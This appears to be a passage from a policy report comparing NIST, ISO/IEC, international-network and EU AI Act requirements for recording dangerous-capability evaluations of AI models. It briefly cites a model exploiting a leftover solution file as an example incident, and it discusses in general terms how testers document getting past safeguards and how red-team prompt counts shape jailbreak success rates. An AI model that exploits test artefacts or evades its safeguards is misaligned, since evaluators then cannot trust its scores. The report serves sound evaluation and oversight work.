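The entry on safeguards fills a serious gap in NIST's examples under Practice 4.1 of its misuse-risk guidance. A model that refuses to answer a virology question scores the same as one that does not know the answer. If one tester switched the safeguards off and another left them on, the second could get a far lower score from an equally capable model. The Network wants testers who try to get past safeguards to document their methods and the observed effects, while NIST asks red teams only for a high-level summary.

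The elicitation log may be the most useful item. Testers record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and why they chose the final configuration. A reader can then tell whether a low score followed a long search for better prompts or a single attempt with the default one. But the log does not have to include hours worked or money spent, so two logs of similar length could reflect very different amounts of effort.

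The Network also asks evaluators to label each run as debugging, development or final. Without these labels, a tester could run the whole test several times and report only the run they preferred, and nobody reading the logs could tell. Preregistration is a stricter protection, in which testers write down and approve their planned experiments before they start testing the model. The Network describes this as best practice in its glossary.

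All of this takes time and storage. The Network accepts that small evaluators may have to set priorities, but it does not say which records they should keep first. The model version, code, prompts and full logs seem the hardest for a second tester to do without, since nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

### Why testers should split the questions

Elicitation can inflate scores. If a tester tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best score, some of the improvement will be real, but some will be luck, because the winning prompt happened to suit those particular questions. The lucky part will disappear on new questions. The Network describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

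Its remedy is to divide the questions into separate sets:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, which the tester reads closely to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the tester leaves alone until the tuning is over and then uses for the reported score.

Many benchmarks come without such a split, so testers have to make their own. The Network asks them to document it clearly, including why they put each question in its set. One reason is that a tester who puts most of the easy questions into the evaluation set will report a better result, even if they didn't mean to.

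A second tester also needs to know the split to repeat the work. If they score the model on all 100 questions using the first tester's final prompt, their score will include questions the first tester used to tune that prompt. If they tune their own prompt without knowing the split, they may tune it on the questions that produced the original score. Either way, the two results don't measure quite the same thing.

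The method suits large benchmarks better than small ones. Beam's developers had 107 virology questions that did not need images. Keeping 25% of these for the final score would have left about 27. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 19 percentage points either way on 27 questions, compared with about 9 on all 107. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. Testers with a small benchmark must still choose between a score that tuning may have inflated and one with a wide margin of error.

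AISI's range is a single long task, so a tester can't split it into some tasks for tuning and others for testing. The tester would have to tune on other, similar tasks, as NIST suggests in the cyber appendix of its misuse-risk guidance.

### Sharing the record

Most of the Network's advice on logs is about keeping them rather than publishing them. Practice 3.2 of NIST's draft covers what evaluators should share. The Princeton University researchers quote its advice that evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" (one for each question). NIST also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Both suggestions are weak, but they go further than the misuse-risk guidance, which a single average would satisfy.

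Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives more detailed advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of several posts by members of the Network. The post advises evaluators to be as open as possible by default and to report at least the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. Including conflicts of interest is a useful addition because many outside evaluators depend on developers for access.

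The post lists three things evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, techniques for getting past safeguards, and questions that could leak into the training data of later models. For dangerous datasets, evaluators can describe how they created and checked the questions, and perhaps publish harmless examples. They can share more sensitive material with trusted bodies, such as governments, and with the developer, who needs the details to fix the problem.

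Canada advises withholding a large proportion of a benchmark's questions to keep them from leaking. Evaluators have not yet agreed on how large that proportion should be. Many second testers will have to write or find their own questions, so they need to know how much the two scores can differ when the questions are different.

### Same questions or similar questions?

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 statistical report NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions that the set might have come from. A score of 83 out of 100 can be the best estimate of both, but with a different error for each.

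Imagine two models that each score 83%. Model A knows 83 of the answers and gets them right every time, and it always fails the other 17. Model B has an 83% chance of success on every question. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance, looks like this in percentage points:

| | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 10 runs |
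|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Model B | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

For *n* questions with *k* runs of each, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: *W* / (*nk*)

generalized accuracy: *Q* / *n* + *W* / (*nk*)

Here *W* is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and *Q* is the variance in success rates from one question to another. More runs reduce the part that contains *W*, but only more questions reduce the part that contains *Q*. For Model A, all the variance is in *Q*, so ten runs are no better than one.

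Suppose a second tester gets 76%. If they gave Model A the same 100 questions, chance cannot explain the difference, and something in the set-up must have changed. If they wrote 100 new questions of the same kind, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 5.3 points, so a gap of 7 points is well within the usual range. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada uses the same score of 83 out of 100 and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% on similar questions.

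A single run isn't enough to distinguish Model A from Model B, so the tester has to ask each question several times and record every result.

Real benchmarks show both patterns. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 models on three common benchmarks. Two tasks in one benchmark had nearly the same average score, about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question in the first task, word problems about tables of penguins, than in the second, logic problems, but their results varied more between questions. The penguin task is therefore closer to Model A and the logic task to Model B.

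Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which can estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It often gives narrower error estimates for generalized accuracy than simple averaging does, but it requires more assumptions. NIST also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model can be clearly better on a particular virology quiz even when there isn't good evidence that it is better at virology.

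None of the three benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, but the reasoning applies to any quiz. It is less helpful for AISI's range, which is effectively a test with one question. Ten attempts give an estimate of how often the model takes over that network, but not of how much its success would vary across other weakly defended networks.

Neither kind of error includes differences between testers. In Practice 3.1, as quoted by the Princeton University researchers, NIST accepts that the analysis may leave out prompt format and the task environment, and that these can cause random or systematic variation. This is the laboratory bias in ISO's model, and a narrow confidence interval does not rule it out. Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should qualify their claims and not extend a result beyond what the test covered. The same limit should apply to claims about the confidence interval.

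### The Princeton comment on reliability

The Princeton researchers argue that accuracy scores don't show how unreliable agents are. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Under the same conditions, an agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed at it on the next. Agents generally coped well with technical faults such as a service timing out, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

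Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. Newer models may also be more consistent.

They want NIST to make reliability a separate objective, measured by consistency, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. They also want every protocol to require repeated runs, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of trials as one setting among others. Their case for repeated runs is strong, because without them a tester cannot estimate repeatability and a second tester cannot judge whether a different result is surprising.

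The link between reliability and danger is less direct. If an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is about 17%, so a company would hesitate to let it work unsupervised. An attacker may need only one success, and the chance of getting at least one in five tries is 99.8%. Unreliability protects the public mainly when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker, such as setting off an alarm. A low consistency score on a dangerous-capability test should therefore not reassure readers.

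The researchers also found mistakes in the answer key of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When they removed the questions with known errors, nearly all agents predicted their own success more accurately, because correct work no longer counted as wrong. A second tester who uses a corrected version of a benchmark may therefore get different results, so the record should identify the versions of both the questions and the code.

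The researchers used a model to check each transcript against a list of rules and found violations that the scores did not show. The most common were incorrect charges and refunds. They strongly support NIST's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts, and want NIST to call releasing them a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. When transcripts involve dangerous capabilities, giving another evaluator controlled access would usually be safer than public release and serve much the same purpose.

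### Tests outside the guidance

NIST AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, which according to Smith work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less suitable when people take part or grading is subjective. NIST expects to publish voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

The Network's document has a narrower scope. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) lists the exclusions: red-teaming, tests of agents, expert assessments, uplift studies, studies of how models tend to behave, and open-world evaluations. The guidance also doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results.

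The exclusion of agents causes the most difficulty for dangerous-capability testing, because the hardest cyber tests use them. The Network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and the records listed above would help someone repeat AISI's test. But it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft, for guidance on scaffolds and the design of the test environment. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document is the Network's first on best practice and that the next ones will give particular attention to agents.

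For uplift studies, the Network refers readers to work by the research organisation RAND, and NIST now has its own draft. Neither document offers red teams much. The Network advises testers who get past a model's safeguards during a capability test to document how they did it, but its guidance doesn't cover red teams whose whole job is to get past safeguards.

The Box Commons also notes that NIST's draft treats evaluation as a one-time event, with no advice on how often to repeat a test or which changes to a model should trigger a new one. This matters because results can differ between versions of the same model, as AISI's did for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. An evaluator who followed all nine practices on the first checkpoint would still have had no guidance on when that result had gone out of date.

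## What must a test record contain under ISO/IEC standards?

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), requires AI testers to keep the same documents they would keep for any other software. It is the first published part of a series on testing AI. The required documents have a place for most of what a second tester needs to know, but they are so general that a tester could complete all of them without mentioning the token budget. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is stricter because it requires a laboratory's records to contain enough information for someone to repeat the work. Neither publication was written for dangerous-capability tests.

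### Requirements, advice and conformance

ISO documents use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility, as Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) explain in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft that follows the same conventions. Conforming is voluntary, but an organisation's claim to conform is valid only if it has met every "shall".

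The two "shall" statements in Part 2 that matter most for records require testers to follow the test processes in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 and to produce their documentation in accordance with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3. IEEE, an engineers' association, publishes the 29119 software-testing series jointly with ISO and IEC. Part 2 therefore takes its rules on records from a standard for ordinary software. It cites 29119-3 without a date, so the latest edition applies and the requirements can change without a revision of Part 2.

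Other provisions are weaker. Testers "should" identify and document the stakeholders, and the annexes, including one with an example risk assessment, are only informative. Part 2 is also a Technical Specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when full agreement on an International Standard is not yet possible.

An organisation can claim full conformance with 29119-3 by meeting all the requirements, or tailored conformance by leaving some out and recording its reasons. Either way, it can rename or combine the documents as long as they contain the required information. Outsiders can learn very little from a claim of tailored conformance without the list of omissions.

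Companies also use looser terms. SGS, a large testing company, offers AI testing, including red-teaming, that it calls "aligned with" the 42119 and 29119 series (*Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*, 2026). That wording doesn't commit SGS to meeting every requirement, and ISO and IEC have not yet published the part of 42119 on red-teaming. Customers who want to rely on such a test would need to ask which requirements the testers met.

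### The documents, applied to a cyber test

The 29119 series divides testing into three levels. At the top, an organisation sets its general testing policy. Below that, managers plan, monitor and close each round of tests, and at the lowest level testers prepare and run them. Each level produces documents, which either go to a person, such as a status report for a project manager, or are used in the next step of the work, such as a test plan that testers follow.

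The table lists the main documents for one round of testing. The right-hand column illustrates where information about AISI's range, "The Last Ones", could go. It does not describe AISI's own files.

| Document in 29119-3 | What it contains | On AISI's range |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Scope, risks, approach, staff, schedule and completion criteria | The model, the threat, ten attempts and the limit of 100 million tokens each |
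| Test case specification | Starting conditions, inputs and expected results | The attacker's foothold, the prompt and the 32 milestones |
| Test procedure specification | The order of the test cases and the steps for running them | How to reset the network and start the scaffold |
| Test data requirements | The data the tests need | The accounts and files on the simulated machines |
| Test environment requirements | Hardware, software, tools and access | The network, the scaffold, internet access and any safeguards |
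| Readiness reports | Whether the data and environment are ready | A check that the 32 steps are possible before the first attempt |
| Actual results and test results | What happened, and whether it met the criteria | The transcripts and the grader's decisions |
| Test execution log | What the testers ran and when, with any notable events | Start and end times, crashes and restarts |
| Incident report | An unexpected event that someone should investigate | A model that finds a leftover solution file |
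| Test completion report | Results, departures from the plan and remaining risks | 3 takeovers in 10 attempts, and the warning that scores were still rising at the token limit |

This structure has an advantage over NIST's documentation list for capability tests because it separates the plan from the results. If testers planned ten attempts but logged twenty, a reader can see the change, and the testers should explain it in the completion report. NIST's list includes only a description of the method, which a developer could write after seeing the scores. The advantage depends on testers preserving the original plan, since someone could quietly edit it later.

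The concept of an expected result fits dangerous-capability tests less well. Ordinary software passes a test if its output matches the expected result. A model that takes over a simulated network meets the test's success criterion, but that is a bad result for its developer. The tester has to define success for the attacker, and somebody else has to decide how much success is acceptable. The outcome is also a rate, such as 3 successes in 10 attempts, whereas under 29119-3 each attempt has its own pass-or-fail result. The completion report can include the rate, but 29119-3 sets no minimum number of attempts for calculating it.

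Part 2 has a similar difficulty with misuse. In what ISO and IEC call model testing, the tester checks that a model performs acceptably "within the intended context of use", and helping with a biological weapon falls outside that context. A tester can still cover misuse through Part 2's risk-based approach. They identify possible risks, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, combine the two into a level of exposure, rank the risks and choose tests for the most serious. But Part 2 suggests estimating likelihood from the quality of the requirements, the abilities of the staff, and the complexity and history of the system. Those factors help to predict bugs, but a tester would learn more about misuse from NIST's threat profiles.

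Part 2 also defines test data as separate from both the training data and the validation data, which developers use to compare candidate models. Under this definition, virology questions that leaked into a model's training data would not qualify as test data, and questions used to tune a prompt would be closer to validation data. However, the definition does not by itself require testers to look for leaks or report how much the sets overlap.

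The largest gap is that 29119-3 has no field for temperature, token budget, number of attempts or elicitation effort. A careful tester would record all of these settings in the test plan or the environment requirements, but a tester could omit them and still fill in every heading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists them much more precisely in its guidance on automated tests. Testers can use 29119-3 to decide which documents to keep and the Network's guidance to decide what to put in them.

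Part 2 goes further on repeat testing than NIST's benchmark guidance, which The Box Commons criticised for treating evaluation as a one-time event. ISO and IEC call it "essential" to monitor a model by periodically repeating the first tests, which later testers can do only if the first testers recorded what they did. But ISO and IEC write "essential" rather than "shall" or "should", so an organisation that never repeats a test could still claim to conform.

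### The unpublished parts

Three other parts of the series are relevant to frontier models. ISO and IEC had published none of them when the standards bodies last updated the listings below in 2026, and there is no public evidence that this had changed by December. The descriptions below therefore cover expected content, which testers cannot conform to yet.

| Part | Subject | Latest known stage | What outsiders can read for free |
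|---|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Overview of testing | Published in November 2025 | About half, including the rule on documentation but not the annex that explains it |
| 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft, registered for approval in February 2026 | The first half or so of the first final draft |
| 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Approved work item in August 2026 | A summary of the scope |
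| 42119-8 | Prompt-based generative AI | Approved work item in July 2026 | The scope and the original proposal |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on planning and carrying out red-teaming of any type of AI system, including procedures for documenting and reporting findings. Those procedures could fill the gap that NIST's guidance leaves on red-team results. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025. According to the German standards body DIN, it was still at the approved work item stage in August 2026. The scope describes guidance rather than requirements, so the finished document may not require red teams to list the attacks they tried.

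*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is the ISO/IEC document closest to the tests that AI companies run on their models. It covers prompt-based systems that take text and produce text, and will contain requirements and guidance. It treats safety as one aspect of quality and combines red-teaming with benchmarks. According to the proposal, current methods are fragmented, and a standard would help testers work in "consistent and reproducible ways" and make results easier to compare.

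The proposal also limits what the standard will do. It will describe what a good assessment has to address, but will not give technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. That number can decide the result. Suppose each prompt has a 0.5% chance of getting past a safeguard, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* prompts succeeds is

1 − 0.995^*n*,

which is about 10% for 20 prompts and 92% for 500. Two red teams could both follow the standard and come to opposite conclusions about the same model. If the standard at least makes them record the number of prompts, a reader will be able to see why.

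The planned red-teaming covers only attacks through prompts, not methods such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model's training data. The scope may also exclude some dangerous-capability tests. Virology questions with images are not text-to-text, and it is unclear whether the standard would cover a model that sends text commands to a network through a scaffold.

Singapore has promoted Part 8 as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. It presented the proposal for discussion at a committee meeting in April 2026, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). ISO/IEC reported by June that a working group had prepared a draft, and in July DIN still listed the project as an approved work item.

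ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, which covers verification and validation, is the furthest along. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. National bodies had until September 2025 to vote on the first final draft, and ISO sent it back to the committee in October. The second draft reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, and ANSI, the US standards body, lists the text as a 2026 final draft.

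ISO/IEC's first draft covered three methods: formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a system has some property. For example, an analyst might prove that an image classifier will still recognise a dog if the picture gets slightly darker, by writing the network and the property as equations and using a program to search for a counterexample. According to the draft, this kind of proof is computationally hard for deep neural networks. It would be harder still for a dangerous capability, because nobody knows how to write "cannot help with a cyberattack" as an equation. The draft discusses simulation mostly for physical machines such as self-driving cars, but the reasons for using it (safety, and control over rare conditions) are also good reasons for building a cyber range.

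Part 3 could also confuse testers about which records they must keep. The first draft lists benchmarking under evaluation and says that its three methods complement testing but do not involve it. A company could call a virology quiz an evaluation and argue that Part 2's requirement to document *testing* does not apply. The argument is weak, because Part 2 includes tests of a model's performance, but clearer definitions would rule it out.

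NIST's drafts are free, but checking the ISO/IEC requirements in detail costs money. One reseller charges $243.40 before tax for ISO/IEC's 34-page Part 2, and DIN lists the first draft of Part 3 from €182. ISO and IEC also sell 29119-3 and 17025. These prices are trivial for an AI company, but a member of the public who wants to check a company's claim of conformance has to buy at least two documents.

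### What a testing laboratory has to record

ISO/IEC 17025, whose current edition dates from 2017, applies to laboratories that test or calibrate almost anything, from drinking water to car parts. Their technical records must contain enough information to identify, if possible, what affected the result, and to let someone repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. Staff must record their observations when they make them, with the date and the names of those responsible. If anyone changes a figure later, the laboratory must keep both versions. On AISI's range, that would mean keeping the grader's first decision even after a person had overruled it.

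NIST's phrase "in enough detail to reproduce it" sets a similar aim for developers, but it appears in a voluntary list of examples. An accredited laboratory must follow the rule on records to keep its accreditation, and outside assessors check whether it does.

Testing laboratories also have to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. If the method doesn't allow a rigorous calculation, they estimate the uncertainty from theory or experience. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, a common formula (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for its success rate. A laboratory would have to consider sources of error besides chance, such as its choice of scaffold or grading errors.

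The laboratory's report to the customer must identify the method and the item tested, give the dates and results, and disclose any departure from the method. It must also include the test conditions when readers need them to interpret the results, and the uncertainty when it affects how the results can be used. The laboratory must state that the results relate only to the items it tested. For an AI model, that statement would discourage readers from applying one checkpoint's results to the next.

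A second tester would normally see only the report, because the technical records stay with the laboratory, which has a duty of confidentiality to its customer. ISO/IEC 17025 can therefore ensure that records detailed enough to repeat the test exist, but not that other testers can see them.

### Comparing laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories, where such comparisons are available and appropriate. In a typical comparison, an organiser sends the same item to every participant, and each one tests it in the usual way. The organiser then sets an assigned value, often from the participants' own results, and a standard deviation that represents acceptable variation. Each laboratory gets a score:

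*z* = (*x* − *x*ₐ) / *σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *x*ₐ is the assigned value and *σ* is the standard deviation. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means the laboratory should look for a cause.

Suppose several institutes ran the same model on AISI's range, and the organiser assigned a value of 20 steps with a standard deviation of 2. An institute whose attempts averaged 14 steps would score −3. It might then find that its scaffold was cutting off long outputs. This kind of error is laboratory bias in ISO's accuracy model, and the institute could not have found it by repeating its own test.

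### Why accreditation would be difficult

To accredit a laboratory, an independent body examines its staff, methods, equipment and records, usually for a specific list of tests, and repeats the examination at intervals. This gives outsiders who cannot see the records some reason to believe that the records exist and are adequate. Accreditation does not guarantee any particular result. A developer's own laboratory could also apply if it controlled the threats to its impartiality, although many readers would still prefer an outside tester.

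Frontier testing has no agreed method. A laboratory could still be accredited using a method it developed itself, provided it validates the method by showing that it is fit for its purpose. But two accredited institutes could then test the same model with different scaffolds and get very different scores, even if each followed its own method correctly. Agreeing on a single scaffold would bring the scores closer together, but it might hold back newer models that work better with another one. A standard that took several years to negotiate could easily be out of date by the time ISO published it.

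Evaluators also lack a stable reference item. A laboratory that measures lead in water can check its equipment on a sample with a known amount of lead. An AI evaluator would need a model with a known score. Open-weight models (those whose developers have released the weights) are the best candidates, because an institute that keeps a copy can test the same model years later. The score would still depend on elicitation, so the institutes would have to agree on a protocol before assigning a value. The reference model would also have to be strong enough to make some progress on the test, because a model that can make none on a hard cyber range would score zero however well or badly the laboratory ran it.

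A network of government AI institutes has begun making some comparisons through joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the proposal for Part 8. A regular scheme would need more participants with access to the same models, and a safe way for them to share hazardous questions.

The rules for checking conformance are also at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), a 24-page draft numbered 42007, offers a framework for designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. These schemes set out who checks an organisation, against which requirements and how. The draft came out in August 2026, so anyone who wants to certify dangerous-capability tests still has to design their own scheme.

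### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to speed up the development of standards by writing the first versions itself, which it calls "zero drafts" because they come before the formal process starts. It announced the project in March 2025 and chose two subjects, the testing of AI and the documentation of datasets and models.

NIST publishes a draft, collects comments, revises the text and submits it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the document and the subcommittee accepts it, national bodies negotiate the text, and NIST becomes one contributor among many. Either committee could decline the draft or rewrite it entirely, so neither zero draft is a reliable guide to what ISO will require.

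#### The outline on testing

NIST took comments on its draft on testing until September 2025 and still described it as a draft outline in August 2026. NIST's *Outline* (2025) says the field is changing too fast for a standard to prescribe specific methods, so the document would be a framework to help testers choose and justify their own.

Under this approach, NIST proposes that documentation go beyond a list of settings to explain how the testers chose their objectives and made each characteristic measurable, whether they followed proper procedures, and how far the results will still apply as time passes or conditions change. It also calls for a longer methods section than in other fields, with more discussion of the reasons for each choice. Readers should learn what the testers could not measure, how uncertain and how general the results are, and why the testers prioritized one objective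 over another.

These explanations would help a second tester, especially when two results differ, but that tester would also need the settings themselves, such as the exact token budget and not only the reason for choosing a large one.

The outline also shows how difficult it will be to agree on terms. NIST defines testing as one method of evaluation, and gives the example of scoring a system on how many questions from a fixed set it answers correctly. Part 3's first draft classes benchmarking as a form of evaluation and treats evaluation as separate from testing. NIST intends to stay as close as possible to ISO's existing definitions, but it can't easily match both Part 2 and Part 3 unless the two parts agree with each other.

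NIST also defines testing strictly, as following "a specified, repeatable, measurable, achievable, and relevant procedure". A fixed quiz meets this definition, but red teaming that invents new attacks as it goes probably does not. NIST acknowledges that for many AI systems the relevant variables are hard to specify or hold constant, and that some characteristics cannot be evaluated as rigorously as high-assurance work requires. These obstacles would also make a frontier test hard to accredit.

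#### The draft on documentation

The other draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz, is much further along. It was the first full zero draft NIST released, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), and the comment period closed on 16 September 2026. It covers documents for the public, so it sets no rules for the fuller record a tester keeps internally.

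The draft has a short basic template for models and a more detailed "default profile". In the basic template, the only required field is information that identifies the model, and evaluation is optional. The default profile raises evaluation to a recommendation. Amironesei and Dunietz give these designations to the entries that matter most for capability tests:

| Entry in the default profile | Designation | What a second tester could learn |
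|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Required | Which model the document describes |
| Evaluation methodology | Recommended | How the developer measured performance, and what people and programs each did |
| Evaluation datasets | Recommended | Which questions or tasks the developer used, or their main characteristics if they are secret |
| Metrics and results | Recommended | The scores |
| Third-party evaluation | Optional | Who else tested the model, and with what access |
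| Reliability of the evaluation | Optional | Confidence intervals, and how stable and reproducible the results are |
| Risk and impact analyses | Recommended only after publicly documented harm from this model or a similar one | Known vulnerabilities and remaining risks |

A developer must give enough information for a reader to tell whether a particular model is the one in the document, which would help prevent confusion between two checkpoints. The developer may also include a cryptographic signature, which lets anyone with the model's files confirm they have the right ones, but this is optional.

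But under the rest of the table, a developer could publish no capability results and still conform to the default profile. Information on reproducibility is optional even for developers who publish results. The condition on risk analyses also works badly for new dangers. If a developer discovered that its model was the first that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, no such harm would have occurred yet, so the draft would not recommend including the analysis.

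The draft also defines a model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters. Output filters are part of the wider system, and a scaffold would be too. Amironesei and Dunietz leave systems for later because documentation practices for them are less mature. But a cyber range score measures a model running in a scaffold, with its safeguards on or off, and a document about the model alone may omit which scaffold was used.

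Anyone can make the template stricter for a particular use by writing a profile, which can add fields or make optional fields required but cannot relax the basic template. A group of evaluators could write a profile for frontier models that required testers to record the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. A body that runs a conformity assessment scheme could also treat a profile's recommendations as requirements. Companies that claim conformance must say whether they mean the basic template or a specific profile. Conformance with the basic template would mean almost nothing for dangerous-capability tests.

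## What do the EU AI Act and its code of practice require providers to document?

Unlike NIST's guidance and the ISO/IEC standards, the EU's AI Act is binding law for companies that offer the most advanced AI models in the EU. They must test these models and document the tests, but the Act has only a few lines on what the documents should contain. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it give a long report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They only have to publish a summary, so the AI Office sees far more of the test record than most independent testers do.

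### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, which is roughly equivalent to red-teaming. According to Recital 114, providers should carry out the necessary evaluations before the model first goes on the market, and either their own staff or independent outsiders can do the adversarial testing.

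Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep. Section 2, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and results. The strategies must include criteria, metrics and a method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, providers must also describe how they arranged adversarial testing.

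For a test like AISI's network range, the criterion might be full takeover of the network, and the metric might be the share of attempts that succeed. One limitation would be the lack of active defenders. Section 2 does not mention token budgets, scaffolds, the number of attempts or transcripts, although a "detailed description" could include them all.

Article 55 also calls for standardised protocols, which don't yet exist for many dangerous capabilities. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development. Annex XI allows providers to use "other evaluation methodologies" as well as public protocols and tools. A provider can therefore rely on a test that no outsider has seen, as long as it describes the test in detail.

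The Commission uses the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide to which models the rules cover. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, above which a model is legally presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

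These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). For models put on the market before the duties began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models may not have a full record yet.

### How the code works

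The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance with the Act by other means. According to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

According to the code's glossary, signatories must cover at least the items that follow the word "including", while items after "e.g." are only examples. A signatory therefore has less freedom over the main contents of its report than a developer has with NIST's list of examples. But the suggested ways of showing that a test is reproducible follow an "e.g.", so they are optional.

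### What signatories have to test

Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also look for other risks. For each risk, they write scenarios of how it could come about, which serve much the same purpose as NIST's threat profiles.

Under Measure 3.2, signatories test the model with methods that suit the model and the risk, such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations. They must also do some open-ended testing, meant to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in a fixed test. Open-ended testing is sensible for safety but harder to document, because testers often decide what to try next as they go.

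Signatories must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market. During development they can also run lighter tests, which need not meet the quality standard in Appendix 3. A second tester should therefore check which kind of test produced a score before trying to reproduce it.

The code also requires signatories to define measurable capability thresholds for each of the four main risks in a separate document, the Safety and Security Framework. They must include at least one level the model has not reached and explain how they use these levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable. NIST dropped a similar item from its 2025 draft.

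Signatories must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming it. Many of the tests will be over by then, so a company could still adjust a threshold after seeing a score. If it changed an existing Framework, however, it would have to record how and why in a changelog.

### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report is the main test record that leaves the company. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out its contents. These are the parts that matter most for someone checking a test:

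| Content of the Model Report | Measure | How it helps a second tester |
|---|---|---|
| The model versions on the market or in use, and how they differ | 7.1 | Helps to identify the version to test |
| The system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message) | 7.1 | Allows the same starting instructions |
| Why the risks are acceptable, and when that reasoning would no longer hold | 7.2 | Shows what the company concluded from the scores |
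| All results relevant to understanding the risks | 7.3 | Gives something to compare with |
| How the company ran and scored the tests, which tasks it used and how it elicited the model's abilities | 7.3 | Describes the method |
| Comparisons with human scores where applicable, and across model versions and test settings | 7.3 | Shows how much the score moves |
| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | 7.3 | Gives a direct view of the model's behaviour |
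| The access and resources that internal and external testers had | 7.3 | Shows how much the testers could do |
| Available reports by external evaluators | 7.4 | May provide an independent result |

This list is fuller than NIST's. Signatories must describe their elicitation, which NIST's main documentation list leaves out, and include "all results" that are relevant, so they shouldn't report only the run that looks best. Under Measure 7.3, they also compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model, which helps distinguish refusal from inability.

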